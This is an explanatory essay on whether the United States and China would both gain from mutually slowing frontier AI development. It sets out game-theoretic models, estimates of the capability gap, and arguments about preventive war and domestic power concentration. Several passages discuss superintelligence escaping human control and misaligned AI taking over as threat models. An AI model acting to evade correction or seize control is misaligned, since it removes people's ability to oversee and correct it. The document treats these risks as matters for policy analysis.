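# Would the United States and China both gain from slowing AI development? The argument for mutual restraint and what leaders in each country believe

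## What the argument claims

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in both countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Some also want to build superintelligence, which would greatly exceed human performance in nearly all cognitive work. Some scholars argue that the two countries would do better to limit this work together than to race to finish it. Mutual restraint means that both governments limit the pace or level of their most advanced AI development, whether by treaty, informal understanding or matched national rules. In a race, each government pursues AI as fast as it can for fear that the other will get ahead.

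The argument starts from the premise that only one country can gain the prize for coming first, but both would suffer the worst harm. That harm is loss of control, in which a superintelligent system acts against its developers' intentions and people can no longer correct it. If that happened, it would matter little whose laboratory had built the system. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model the choice between racing and a moratorium, and treat loss of control as a public cost that threatens both the developer and its rival.

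Public calls to slow AI development made the question pressing in 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes the essay's main caveat, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further. That lead is a matter of months. A slowdown that China joined could go beyond that limit, so people who want a longer one ask whether Beijing could gain from it too.

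### Better than what?

The argument for mutual restraint is that the United States and China would each be better off with an agreed limit on AI development than if both raced. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves at least one party better off and none worse off compared with some baseline. Here the baseline is both countries racing, which gives each some chance of winning, some chance of losing, and some chance of a disaster that ruins both. An American official who expects to win may instead compare restraint with victory, which makes restraint look worse, but choosing to race doesn't guarantee victory.

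Each country faces four possible outcomes: both hold back, both race, it races while the other holds back, or it holds back while the other races. How a country ranks these outcomes determines which game it is playing. The table ranks them from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Game | Both restrain | Both race | I race alone | I wait alone | Does mutual restraint beat mutual racing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
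| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Trust dilemma | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Deadlock | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | No |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back too. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 2, even though each would get 3 if both held back.

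A trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, differs only in how a country ranks its top two outcomes. The country would rather stop together with its rival than carry on alone, which makes sense if it thinks the risk of losing control of its own system outweighs the benefit of getting ahead. It still races if it expects its rival to race, because stopping alone is its worst outcome. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both countries stop and one where both race, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

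Deadlock swaps the middle two outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma ranking, so a country prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. It might be confident of winning, think the danger is small, or value the medicine and economic growth that fast progress might bring. An agreement would leave such a country worse off, so mutual restraint is not a Pareto improvement over mutual racing, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma.

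In a fourth ranking, a country sees racing as so dangerous that it would wait even if its rival raced. If both countries felt this way, neither would need a treaty, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Safe Harmony".

Two countries that are racing could be in any of the three games in the table, so the fact that they are racing doesn't show whether they would gain from stopping. They could also be in different rows. If the leader sees a deadlock and the follower sees a prisoner's dilemma, restraint helps the follower and hurts the leader, and it is a Pareto improvement only if the follower compensates the leader. It isn't obvious which country would be the reluctant one, because a freeze locks in the leader's advantage, which the follower should resent, but also requires the leader to give up its better odds of winning outright.

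### Three questions that people run together

The argument involves three separate questions: whether restraint would be better for both countries, whether it would hold once agreed, and whether leaders in Washington and Beijing believe either claim. The answers can differ. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint is better for both sides but collapses unless something changes the payoffs, such as inspections backed by penalties. In a trust dilemma, it can hold without penalties, provided each side can be confident that the other is complying.

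In public arguments, people often answer one of these questions as if it were another. Roussel and colleagues describe critics who grant that states might be better off with a mutual moratorium but object that each would have a reason to break it. This objection is about whether restraint would hold. The same preprint quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. That may well be right, but it is a claim about waiting alone, the outcome with rank 1 in every row of the table, so even strong supporters of a treaty can agree with it.

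Leaders' beliefs need separate treatment because governments act on the payoffs they perceive. Leaders who see AI as an ordinary industrial technology will behave as if in deadlock, even if the real dangers put them in a trust dilemma. Leaders could also make the opposite mistake and give up benefits for nothing because they fear a catastrophe that was never likely. A moratorium could also fail for practical reasons even if it served both states, Roussel and colleagues note, for example because neither can check what the other is doing.

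### What restraint could mean

Proposals for restraint differ greatly in how much each country would have to give up. The mildest are shared red lines, where both governments rule out particular acts or systems (such as an AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons) and otherwise carry on as before. A speed limit would let development continue more slowly, perhaps by capping the computing power used in a single training run or requiring tests before each increase in capability.

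A pause would stop the training of the most advanced systems for a time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that employs two of the seven people who wrote *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed its open letter. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it.

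The argument is stronger for some of these measures than for others. Red lines require each country to give up little, so it is hard to see either being in deadlock over a sensible one. But they also let the race continue, so the gain is small. A ban on superintelligence would remove the largest danger but also give up the largest prize, so whether both countries gain depends almost entirely on how likely loss of control is and how much the winner would stand to gain. Someone who thinks the danger is remote should expect a ban to leave both countries poorer. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that superintelligence has no agreed definition, which makes it hard to specify what a ban would cover.

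Pauses and speed limits fall somewhere between, and their value depends on what people do with the time. A six-month pause would have some value for both countries if safety research advanced during it, but it might be worse than no pause if both stockpiled chips for the day it ended, because the race would then restart faster. A speed limit would preserve some of the benefits, but the two governments would have to agree on what counts as equally slow when one country has far more computing power than the other.

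Evidence for one form of restraint is not necessarily evidence for the others. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, for instance, a state either pauses completely or races. They leave the option of continuing with more attention to safety for later work. Their result is about a moratorium and provides little evidence about red lines.

### How far apart the two countries are

The size of the American lead limits how long the United States could slow down by itself. It also affects how quickly China could get ahead if it broke an agreement that the United States kept.

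The most widely used measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining scores on many tests into one number. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. This roughly matches the gap between China and the United States, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a leading Chinese model from April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released in November 2025.

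The four-month figure is generous to open models. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best model overall was not statistically significantly better. The average lag grows to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher to count as having caught up. The gap averaged eight points, which is about seven months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that a separate Epoch AI analysis found for the frontier since September 2024. Epoch AI's direct comparison of the two countries, which ran from 2023 to December 2025, also found an average lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

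Most other estimates from 2026 are similar. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from late in the year, estimates the lag at six and a half months. Ahmed (2026) reported at the end of November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that it could reach nine months.

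The gap looks small when measured in percentages. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent in October on LiveBench, a public test, down from about 15 per cent earlier in the year. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in the spring, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures can be consistent with the estimates in months. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 on LiveBench against 83.4 for Anthropic's best, and a couple of points near the top of a test can take a long time to make up. Months are the more useful unit for deciding how long a country could safely pause.

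The gap also varies by field, and the evidence on hacking is mixed. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the Chinese GLM-5.2, the most capable open model it had tested on cyber tasks, trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, it fell well short of the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

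All of these figures describe models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too small because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best systems. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* adds that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. It also says that GLM-5.3, a later Chinese model, is probably narrower than its top American rivals.

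Test scores also don't show what keeps China close. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and on that basis alone researchers would expect China to lag by about 13 months, according to 80,000 Hours. The article attributes the shorter actual lag to distillation, in which a laboratory puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own to imitate the answers. It also reports that American chips, which Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent abroad, will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. The article's author favours slowing down, which may explain the emphasis, but if the account is right, it weakens the common worry that China would overtake the United States during a slowdown. Chinese laboratories that rely on American models would still close in on them if those models stopped improving, but to overtake them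 they would have to make progress without a stronger model to copy and with far fewer chips.

People who fear a Chinese victory often point to other factors the index omits, such as talent, electricity, data and how quickly businesses adopt AI. Qian considers talent and electricity and concludes that neither would matter much during a slowdown, because China's tightest constraint is the supply of advanced chips and memory. Several people in Washington told her that the United States should first widen its lead and would then be more comfortable slowing down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, none of them seemed to have a clear answer.

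## The case that a race harms both countries

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that pursuing a decisive lead would put the United States in more danger. The people in Washington who told Qian that the country should widen its lead before slowing down assumed that a wider lead would make it safer. A month before the paper was written, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had called for a race to AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

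Supporters of such a project believe that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower its rivals despite their nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, wrote that perhaps only nuclear weapons have given a comparable advantage. If he is right, the United States has to build superintelligence first.

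Katzke and Futerman accept this premise for the sake of argument, and also assume that governments understand what is at stake and care above all about their own survival. They find that, under these assumptions, a country in a race would have to get past three dangers in turn. Its rivals might go to war to stop the project. If it finished the system, the country might lose control of it. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system might take over the country.

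Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give a slightly different list of dangers: defeat, war and loss of control. They treat tyranny at home as a further problem. They include defeat because racing affects how hard the rival tries. They doubt that China is now racing for superintelligence, and worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

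### How a lead could bring on a war

Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other largely because each could still destroy the other's cities after a first strike. An American system that could disable China's nuclear forces would remove that deterrent, and China's survival would then depend on American goodwill. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect Beijing to see a project to build such a system as a threat to the state's existence well before it works. Beijing would also have a deadline for any attack, which would be hopeless once the system was running.

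Katzke and Futerman have a limited attack in mind, since an all-out nuclear war would be as bad for China as an American victory. China might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to wipe out the American lead without provoking full retaliation. Katzke and Futerman think the non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because the attacker could expect a milder response. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, since players don't face the real consequences of starting a war.

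China could try theft instead. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a spy who copied them would have the finished model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to develop. Even the Manhattan Project's secrets leaked to the Soviet Union. Extreme security might reduce the risk, but it would be expensive and would put off some of the best researchers. It would also tend to concentrate the work in a few places, making the project easier to destroy.

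So the United States would face a dilemma. If its secrets leaked, China would keep up and the United States would lose its lead. If they didn't leak, China would fall behind and have a reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions under which a project could escape this dilemma, and reject each of them:

- China might not realise how much superintelligence matters. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
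- The United States might hide how far it had got. That would be very hard, because the project's power use, construction, supply chains and staff would all give it away.
- China might hold back from attacking because it thought it could still win. That would require a very close race, in which both sides put nearly everything into speed and had no time to spare for safety.

A fourth possibility is that China knows it is losing but still doesn't attack, because an attack seems unlikely to work or too likely to end in nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman answer that a desperate state might gamble on keeping the war limited. The dilemma is more convincing if that gamble is likely.

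### Would a nuclear power attack?

Many specialists doubt that the race would lead to a preventive attack. Burdette and Demelash of RAND, an American research institute known for its work on defence, set out the factors that would make a state more or less likely to attack a rival's AI programme in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest place the RAND paper at the low end of expert estimates of that risk.

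Some of the doubts are practical. Another RAND researcher points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress is also unlikely to be good enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to strike. Rendall and colleagues add that superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, which policymakers are likely to dismiss as science fiction. They doubt that either government would go to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless.

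Despite these doubts, Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems keep building better AI systems.

The Cuban case supports only part of this. President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, and he still chose a naval blockade over an air strike and ended the crisis with a bargain. A Chinese leader trying to judge an American AI project would probably have much poorer evidence. The precedent makes a dangerous confrontation plausible, perhaps over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, but it is weaker evidence that either side would bomb the other's data centres.

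Whether a country attacks also depends on what its leaders believe AI can do, and they may be wrong. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, but they think a rival who feared one might attack anyway. Such a rival might also not distinguish between an American company and the American state. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of the AI company Google DeepMind as an extension of American state power.

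According to the newsletter Import AI's summary, RAND concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This is a problem for supporters of restraint. They want leaders to take superintelligence seriously, because leaders who dismiss it see no reason to slow down, but taking it seriously also gives leaders more reason to strike first.

The United States could also try to reduce the danger of war without slowing down, by convincing China that it would never use its AI to threaten China's survival. Patell and Guest call this strategy "restraint", though it limits only how a country uses AI, not how fast the country develops it. They see two obstacles. The penalty for breaking a promise, such as a damaged reputation or forfeited money, might look large today but seem trivial to a country that had gained overwhelming power. And a sincere promise may not last, because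 governments change and so do the people in them. They think promises probably wouldn't be enough if China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. They are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which China is unsure on both points and needs only enough reassurance not to attack. In that case, the danger of war alone wouldn't justify giving up the race.

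### War by miscalculation

A race could also lead to war without anyone planning a preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they were stronger and enter a war expecting to win. Secret cyberattacks would make this worse, because a country might not know that an enemy had already compromised its forces. The race could also push weaker nuclear powers to let machines make launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

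Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry in *Against racing to AGI* about AI systems that could locate missiles and submarines. Even the impression that a rival had such a system could undermine deterrence. Each side would feel pressure to launch early, before it lost its weapons, and would have to take ambiguous warnings more seriously. These dangers are more plausible than a deliberate strike on data centres because they only require frightened governments to make mistakes in a crisis.

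It is less clear that slowing down would reduce these risks. Miles Brundage and Sarah Kreps take opposing views in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Brundage argues that unrestrained competition leads developers to cut corners and could end in accidents, misuse or violent conflict. Kreps thinks most of the danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows who is ahead or what the technology will do. She thinks getting through this period faster could make the world more stable.

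Kreps is right that a badly designed pause could leave both countries guessing about each other's secret work for years. An agreement that let each country see more of the other's work would shorten that period without speeding up the technology. Her argument also assumes that the arrival of AGI would make the balance of power clearer. If an intelligence explosion followed, the balance could shift faster than either government could measure it.

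### Why a race makes loss of control more likely

Katzke and Futerman argue that the premise behind the race implies a greater risk from losing control of a superintelligence, though they take no position on how likely that loss is. A system able to overpower every foreign military could also overpower its own country's, so losing control of it would be as bad as an outcome can be.

To give the United States a decisive advantage, an American system would have to beat both China's army and its best AI, which would not be far behind. Katzke and Futerman think the American system could get far enough ahead only if AI improved extremely quickly. Methods that controlled one version might then fail on the next, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. Competition would make this worse by drawing people and money away from safety research.

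Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider what would happen if racing doubled the pace of AI development. Each generation of AI would be replaced by a more capable one twice as quickly, so researchers would have half as long to use it for safety work. AI would then reach any given level of danger after less safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that much of this research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and that a failed test is little use to a developer who can't stop without falling behind.

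People who favour racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, so slower development would delay their work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical research, but argue that many of the necessary safeguards are social. Legislatures need time to pass laws and rivals need time to negotiate, and the release of a new model doesn't make either process much faster.

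Technical success would also deal with only one of the five catastrophes that they fear, a takeover by AI whose goals conflict with ours. The others could happen even if every system did what its owners wanted:

- Someone who controlled AGI could use it to seize power for malevolent ends.
- A rival could start a preventive war.
- A series of disruptions could weaken society until it collapsed.
- People could hand over more and more decisions to AI under competitive pressure, until they no longer controlled their institutions.

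Another reply is Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead improves safety, because the leader can use part of it to make the system safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that this depends on several things going well. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without China going to war first. It would then have to intimidate China into accepting its rules, or disarm it without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

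Katzke and Futerman describe a further dilemma. A lead large enough to give a country time for safety work is also large enough to frighten its rival into attacking, while a small lead leaves no time for that work. Anyone who doubts that China would attack can reject the first claim, but the second is harder to reject when the lead is only months.

### Power inside the winning country

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could avoid a war, win the race and keep control of the system, and still lose what it was trying to protect. Most American supporters of racing want to save liberal democracy from a Chinese victory. But a system that gives one state power over all others also gives the people who run it power over everyone else at home. Those people might be the heads of a company, the leader of a government project or members of the security services. A coup would become much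 easier, and courts and elections would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the system.

A race makes this harder to guard against because the work has to be fast and secret. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence compatible with democracy would have to answer to democratic institutions, and perhaps follow constitutional principles even when its operators told it not to, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Designing such a system is a political problem as well as a technical one, and a secret project leaves the public out. Katzke and Futerman suspect that no design would be enough.

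This argument is stronger as a warning to citizens than as a prediction of what governments will do, because some of the people who decide whether to race would gain power by winning, and may not see that as a harm. It also applies differently to China, which has no liberal democracy to lose, although its leaders might fear that whoever ran the project could turn against them. Congress could reduce the danger without China's agreement by strengthening oversight of AI companies and the military, though a race would leave little time for oversight.

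### Why a rational state might build anyway

Katzke and Futerman give an example that seems at first to count against their argument. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it and a 10 per cent chance of losing control, which would threaten human survival. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build the system instead, leading to either loss of control or a decisive Chinese advantage. The American government considers these two outcomes equally bad, so it decides to build because waiting would double the chance of the worst outcome from 10 to 20 per cent.

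A government can therefore understand the danger and still race. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

But the example doesn't show that mutual restraint would be worse than a race. The 20 per cent is the chance that China builds while the United States waits, and an agreement is meant to reduce it. If the United States thought this chance was below 10 per cent, waiting would be safer. It would only need more confidence in China's restraint than in its own ability to control the system.

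Two changes to the example would make waiting the better choice even without an agreement:

- **Add the risk of war.** If building also carried a chance of just over 11 per cent of provoking an equally disastrous war, the total risk of building would exceed 20 per cent.
- **Treat extinction as worse than Chinese dominance.** Suppose that China's project would carry the same 10 per cent risk of losing control as the American one. The United States should then wait if it considers extinction more than two and a quarter times as bad as living under Chinese dominance.

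The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme version of the second position. Discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, he said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of humanity.

A third change to the example works against restraint. In the example, the United States gains nothing from winning except safety. Suppose it also expects a controlled superintelligence to bring wealth, cures and power. With a 90 per cent chance of success, building is worth the risk whenever the gain from success is more than a ninth of the loss from disaster, even if China is certain to wait. If both governments thought this way, each would want to break an agreement that the other kept. They might be in a prisoner's dilemma, or in deadlock if they valued a controlled superintelligence highly enough.

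Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security and not expansion. They conclude that any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both countries prefer that nobody build superintelligence, which makes the situation a trust dilemma. This follows for a government that cares only about survival. A government that also seeks expansion would prefer restraint only if it believed that the risk was large compared with what it could gain.

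Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on what a country should do if it is certain that its opponent will race whatever happens. They think this certainty is unrealistic, because a country's own racing helps persuade its opponent to race.

### Is the prize as large as it looks?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question the premise that Katzke and Futerman grant. AI progress may not have the threshold that supporters of racing often imagine, beyond which the leading AI lets its owner dominate everyone else. If AI instead advances through a long series of levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Coming first would then be worth little unless the winner was also far ahead.

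They give several reasons why it might be hard to get that far ahead. Returns to extra computing power may diminish, which would make it easier to catch up than to push forward. Followers can also catch up by distilling the leader's models or stealing them. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A country about to lose could try sabotage. Even a huge technical lead might not become a military one for some time, because the leader would still need factories to build drones and other weapons.

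An intelligence explosion could get around many of these obstacles by quickly turning a small lead into a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also raise the risk of losing control, and a country that has lost control of its AI has no advantage. They admit that none of this is conclusive. For instance, AI might make companies much better at protecting their models, and then theft would no longer help the trailing country catch up.

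Their two lines of argument also partly conflict. If AGI is unlikely to give anyone a decisive advantage, the gains from racing are smaller, but so are some of the dangers. Nobody could use AGI to dominate the world if it didn't give that kind of power, and a rival who understood this would have less reason to start a war. These risks could remain, however, to the extent that governments mistakenly believe AGI would give a decisive advantage and act on that belief.

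### If AI gives only a modest advantage

Katzke and Futerman's argument is much weaker if superintelligence would give only a modest advantage. They derive each danger from the assumption that the advantage would be decisive, and they accept that gradual progress would probably let other states keep up. China wouldn't need to risk a war over a small American lead, and the people running the American project couldn't so easily overpower their own government. Loss of control would also be less dangerous if the system couldn't defeat an army.

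The fear that drives the race would fade as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country that came second could catch up later, or join with others to resist the winner. They don't count such a competition as a race, because it has no finishing line. But countries would still have ordinary reasons to want better AI quickly, including economic growth, better medicine and a stronger army. Katzke and Futerman's argument hardly counters these reasons, because they aimed it at people who want to race for a decisive advantage. They say that the United States could pursue a general technological lead over China without racing for superintelligence.

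If AI gives the leading country only a modest advantage, the case for restraint rests mainly on the harms AI could do without making any country dominant. People might gradually hand control of their institutions to AI, or a series of disruptions might overwhelm those institutions. A superintelligence might also escape human control. Rival countries might have similar systems that kept its owner from dominating them, but those systems might be no easier to control. Competition would still shorten the time available to deal with these problems. The case for restraint therefore depends on whether they are serious enough to outweigh the benefits of faster progress.

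Not everyone who fears a race wants to limit the pace of development. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States become resilient enough to get through the AGI transition however it unfolds, rather than try to win the race or slow development.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits could last, because better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They see more promise in steering development towards technologies that favour defenders, and in sharing safety research. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want its enemy to lose control of its weapons. The United States and China could share methods for controlling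 AI for the same reason, even if they never agreed to slow down.

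## What formal models and simulations show

The arguments for and against racing depend on how bad a catastrophe would be, how much the winner would gain, and how much faster a careless project would go. Several researchers have built these quantities into game-theoretic models. The models give each country a few options, assign a score to each outcome, and calculate what a self-interested government would choose. Nobody can measure the scores, so the results depend on the values assumed, but they show how large the danger has to be before stopping makes sense.

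Most of this work is about stability. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither country could do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual restraint is stable in a trust dilemma but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Early models of cutting corners

Much of the later work builds on a model in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, teams compete to build powerful AI first. Each team chooses how much care to take, on a continuous scale, and taking more care slows it down. Its choice depends on how capable the teams are, how hostile they are to each other and how much they know about each other's progress.

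As Roussel and colleagues describe the result, teams skimp on safety to stay competitive, which makes a disaster more likely, and knowing too much about a rival's progress can make this worse. Teams are most tempted to skimp when they are nearly level. Openness may therefore fail to calm a race, because a country that learns its rival has caught up may hurry, unless it also learns that the rival has stopped.

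The 2016 model has limited relevance to a treaty because it caps a team's loss from a catastrophe at the value of winning. It therefore can't represent a government that would rather lose the race than risk extinction.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager returned to the question of information in 2024, in "Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races". In "A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence" (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon list it among studies of how to promote cooperation, in this case by changing what the players know. Roussel and colleagues cite both papers to support a different point, that a pause is easier to keep stable the less the winner gains over the loser.

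### The trust dilemma in numbers

Katzke and Futerman use a payoff table to argue that the race is a trust dilemma. Each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, one country gets 2 and the other gets 0, and it matters which gets which.

Game theorists normally list the row player's payoff first. On that reading, a country that holds back while its rival races gets 2, and the racing rival gets 0. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, so there would be no dilemma and no need for trust. This can't be what Katzke and Futerman mean, because their text says that each country should defect if the other does. The numbers match the text only if the column player's payoff comes first. One country's payoffs are then as follows:

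| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, holding back is the better choice for a country as long as it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance (about 11 per cent) that its rival will hold back too. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that the more both countries prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, the less certain each has to be that the other will hold back. They therefore think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

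But the numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on them. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each country would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other would wait too. The payoff for waiting alone matters just as much. In the table it is only one point worse than a mutual race, yet Katzke and Futerman assume elsewhere that being at a rival's mercy is among the worst things that can happen to a state. If waiting alone scored −10, with the other payoffs unchanged, the necessary confidence would rise from 11 to 58 per cent. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but rough inspections might no longer be enough to give each country that confidence.

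Katzke and Futerman rely more on inspections than on promises because, like Patell and Guest, they doubt that the consequences of breaking a promise would matter enough when the stakes are so high.

### RAND's two-country game

Abraham and colleagues developed a fuller model for RAND. Two identical countries choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B, which reflects the benefit of using AGI after a rival has developed it.

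If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, c, which covers loss of control, misuse (for example to make biological weapons) and conflict between great powers.

If only one country accelerates, it gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B), the improvement in its odds multiplied by the value of coming first instead of second. If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma.

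Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and a country that keeps to the baseline has a 30 per cent chance of coming first against an accelerating rival. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.2, which is worth 0.2 × 60, or 12. The table gives one country's payoffs when the shared cost is slightly below and slightly above 12.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 15 |
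|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 70 | 70 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 55 |
| I accelerate alone | 72 | 67 |
| I keep to the baseline alone | 48 | 43 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |

With a cost of 10, a country that trusts its rival completely still does better by accelerating (72 versus 70). With a cost of 15, it does better by keeping to the baseline. In both cases, it should accelerate if it expects its rival to.

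That last result depends on the assumption that one accelerating country brings on the whole shared cost and a second adds nothing to it. Under that assumption, once China has accelerated, the United States can accelerate too without adding to the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two reckless projects were more dangerous than one. In the example, if the second project added a cost of more than 12, a country would do better to stay at the baseline even while its rival accelerated.

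Restraint is also mild in this model, closer to a limit on the speed of development than to a ban. Countries that keep to the baseline still build AGI.

### What repetition changes

Governments can revise their plans as a race goes on, so Abraham and colleagues also model a game in which the countries choose repeatedly. In each round, AGI may arrive and end the game. Until then, the countries benefit from ordinary AI progress.

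If the game is repeated, each country can punish the other for cheating. Each might keep to the baseline until the other accelerates, and then accelerate permanently. A country that cheats gets a head start of only one round before its rival responds, so cheating benefits it mainly if AGI arrives in that round.

This can make a large difference. Suppose that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round and that the returns along the way are the same at either pace. In the example above, the shared cost had to exceed 12 for restraint to be stable, but under the formula that Abraham and colleagues derive for repeated play, it has to exceed only 1.2. However, a round is the time a country takes to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond, so most of this benefit would disappear if detection took years or AGI were close.

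Returns before AGI arrives could also work against restraint. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, cooperation is stable in the long run only if the baseline pace earns both countries more in the meantime than mutual acceleration does. That seems doubtful for a commercial technology, where better products bring in revenue sooner. If mutual acceleration earned each country one extra point per round, the shared cost would have to exceed 10.2 instead of 1.2, because the extra points would add up over many rounds.

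Root (2026) is more pessimistic about the effects of repeated play in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND. He models the United States and China in a series of games, starting with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other, so the stable outcome is mutual sabotage.

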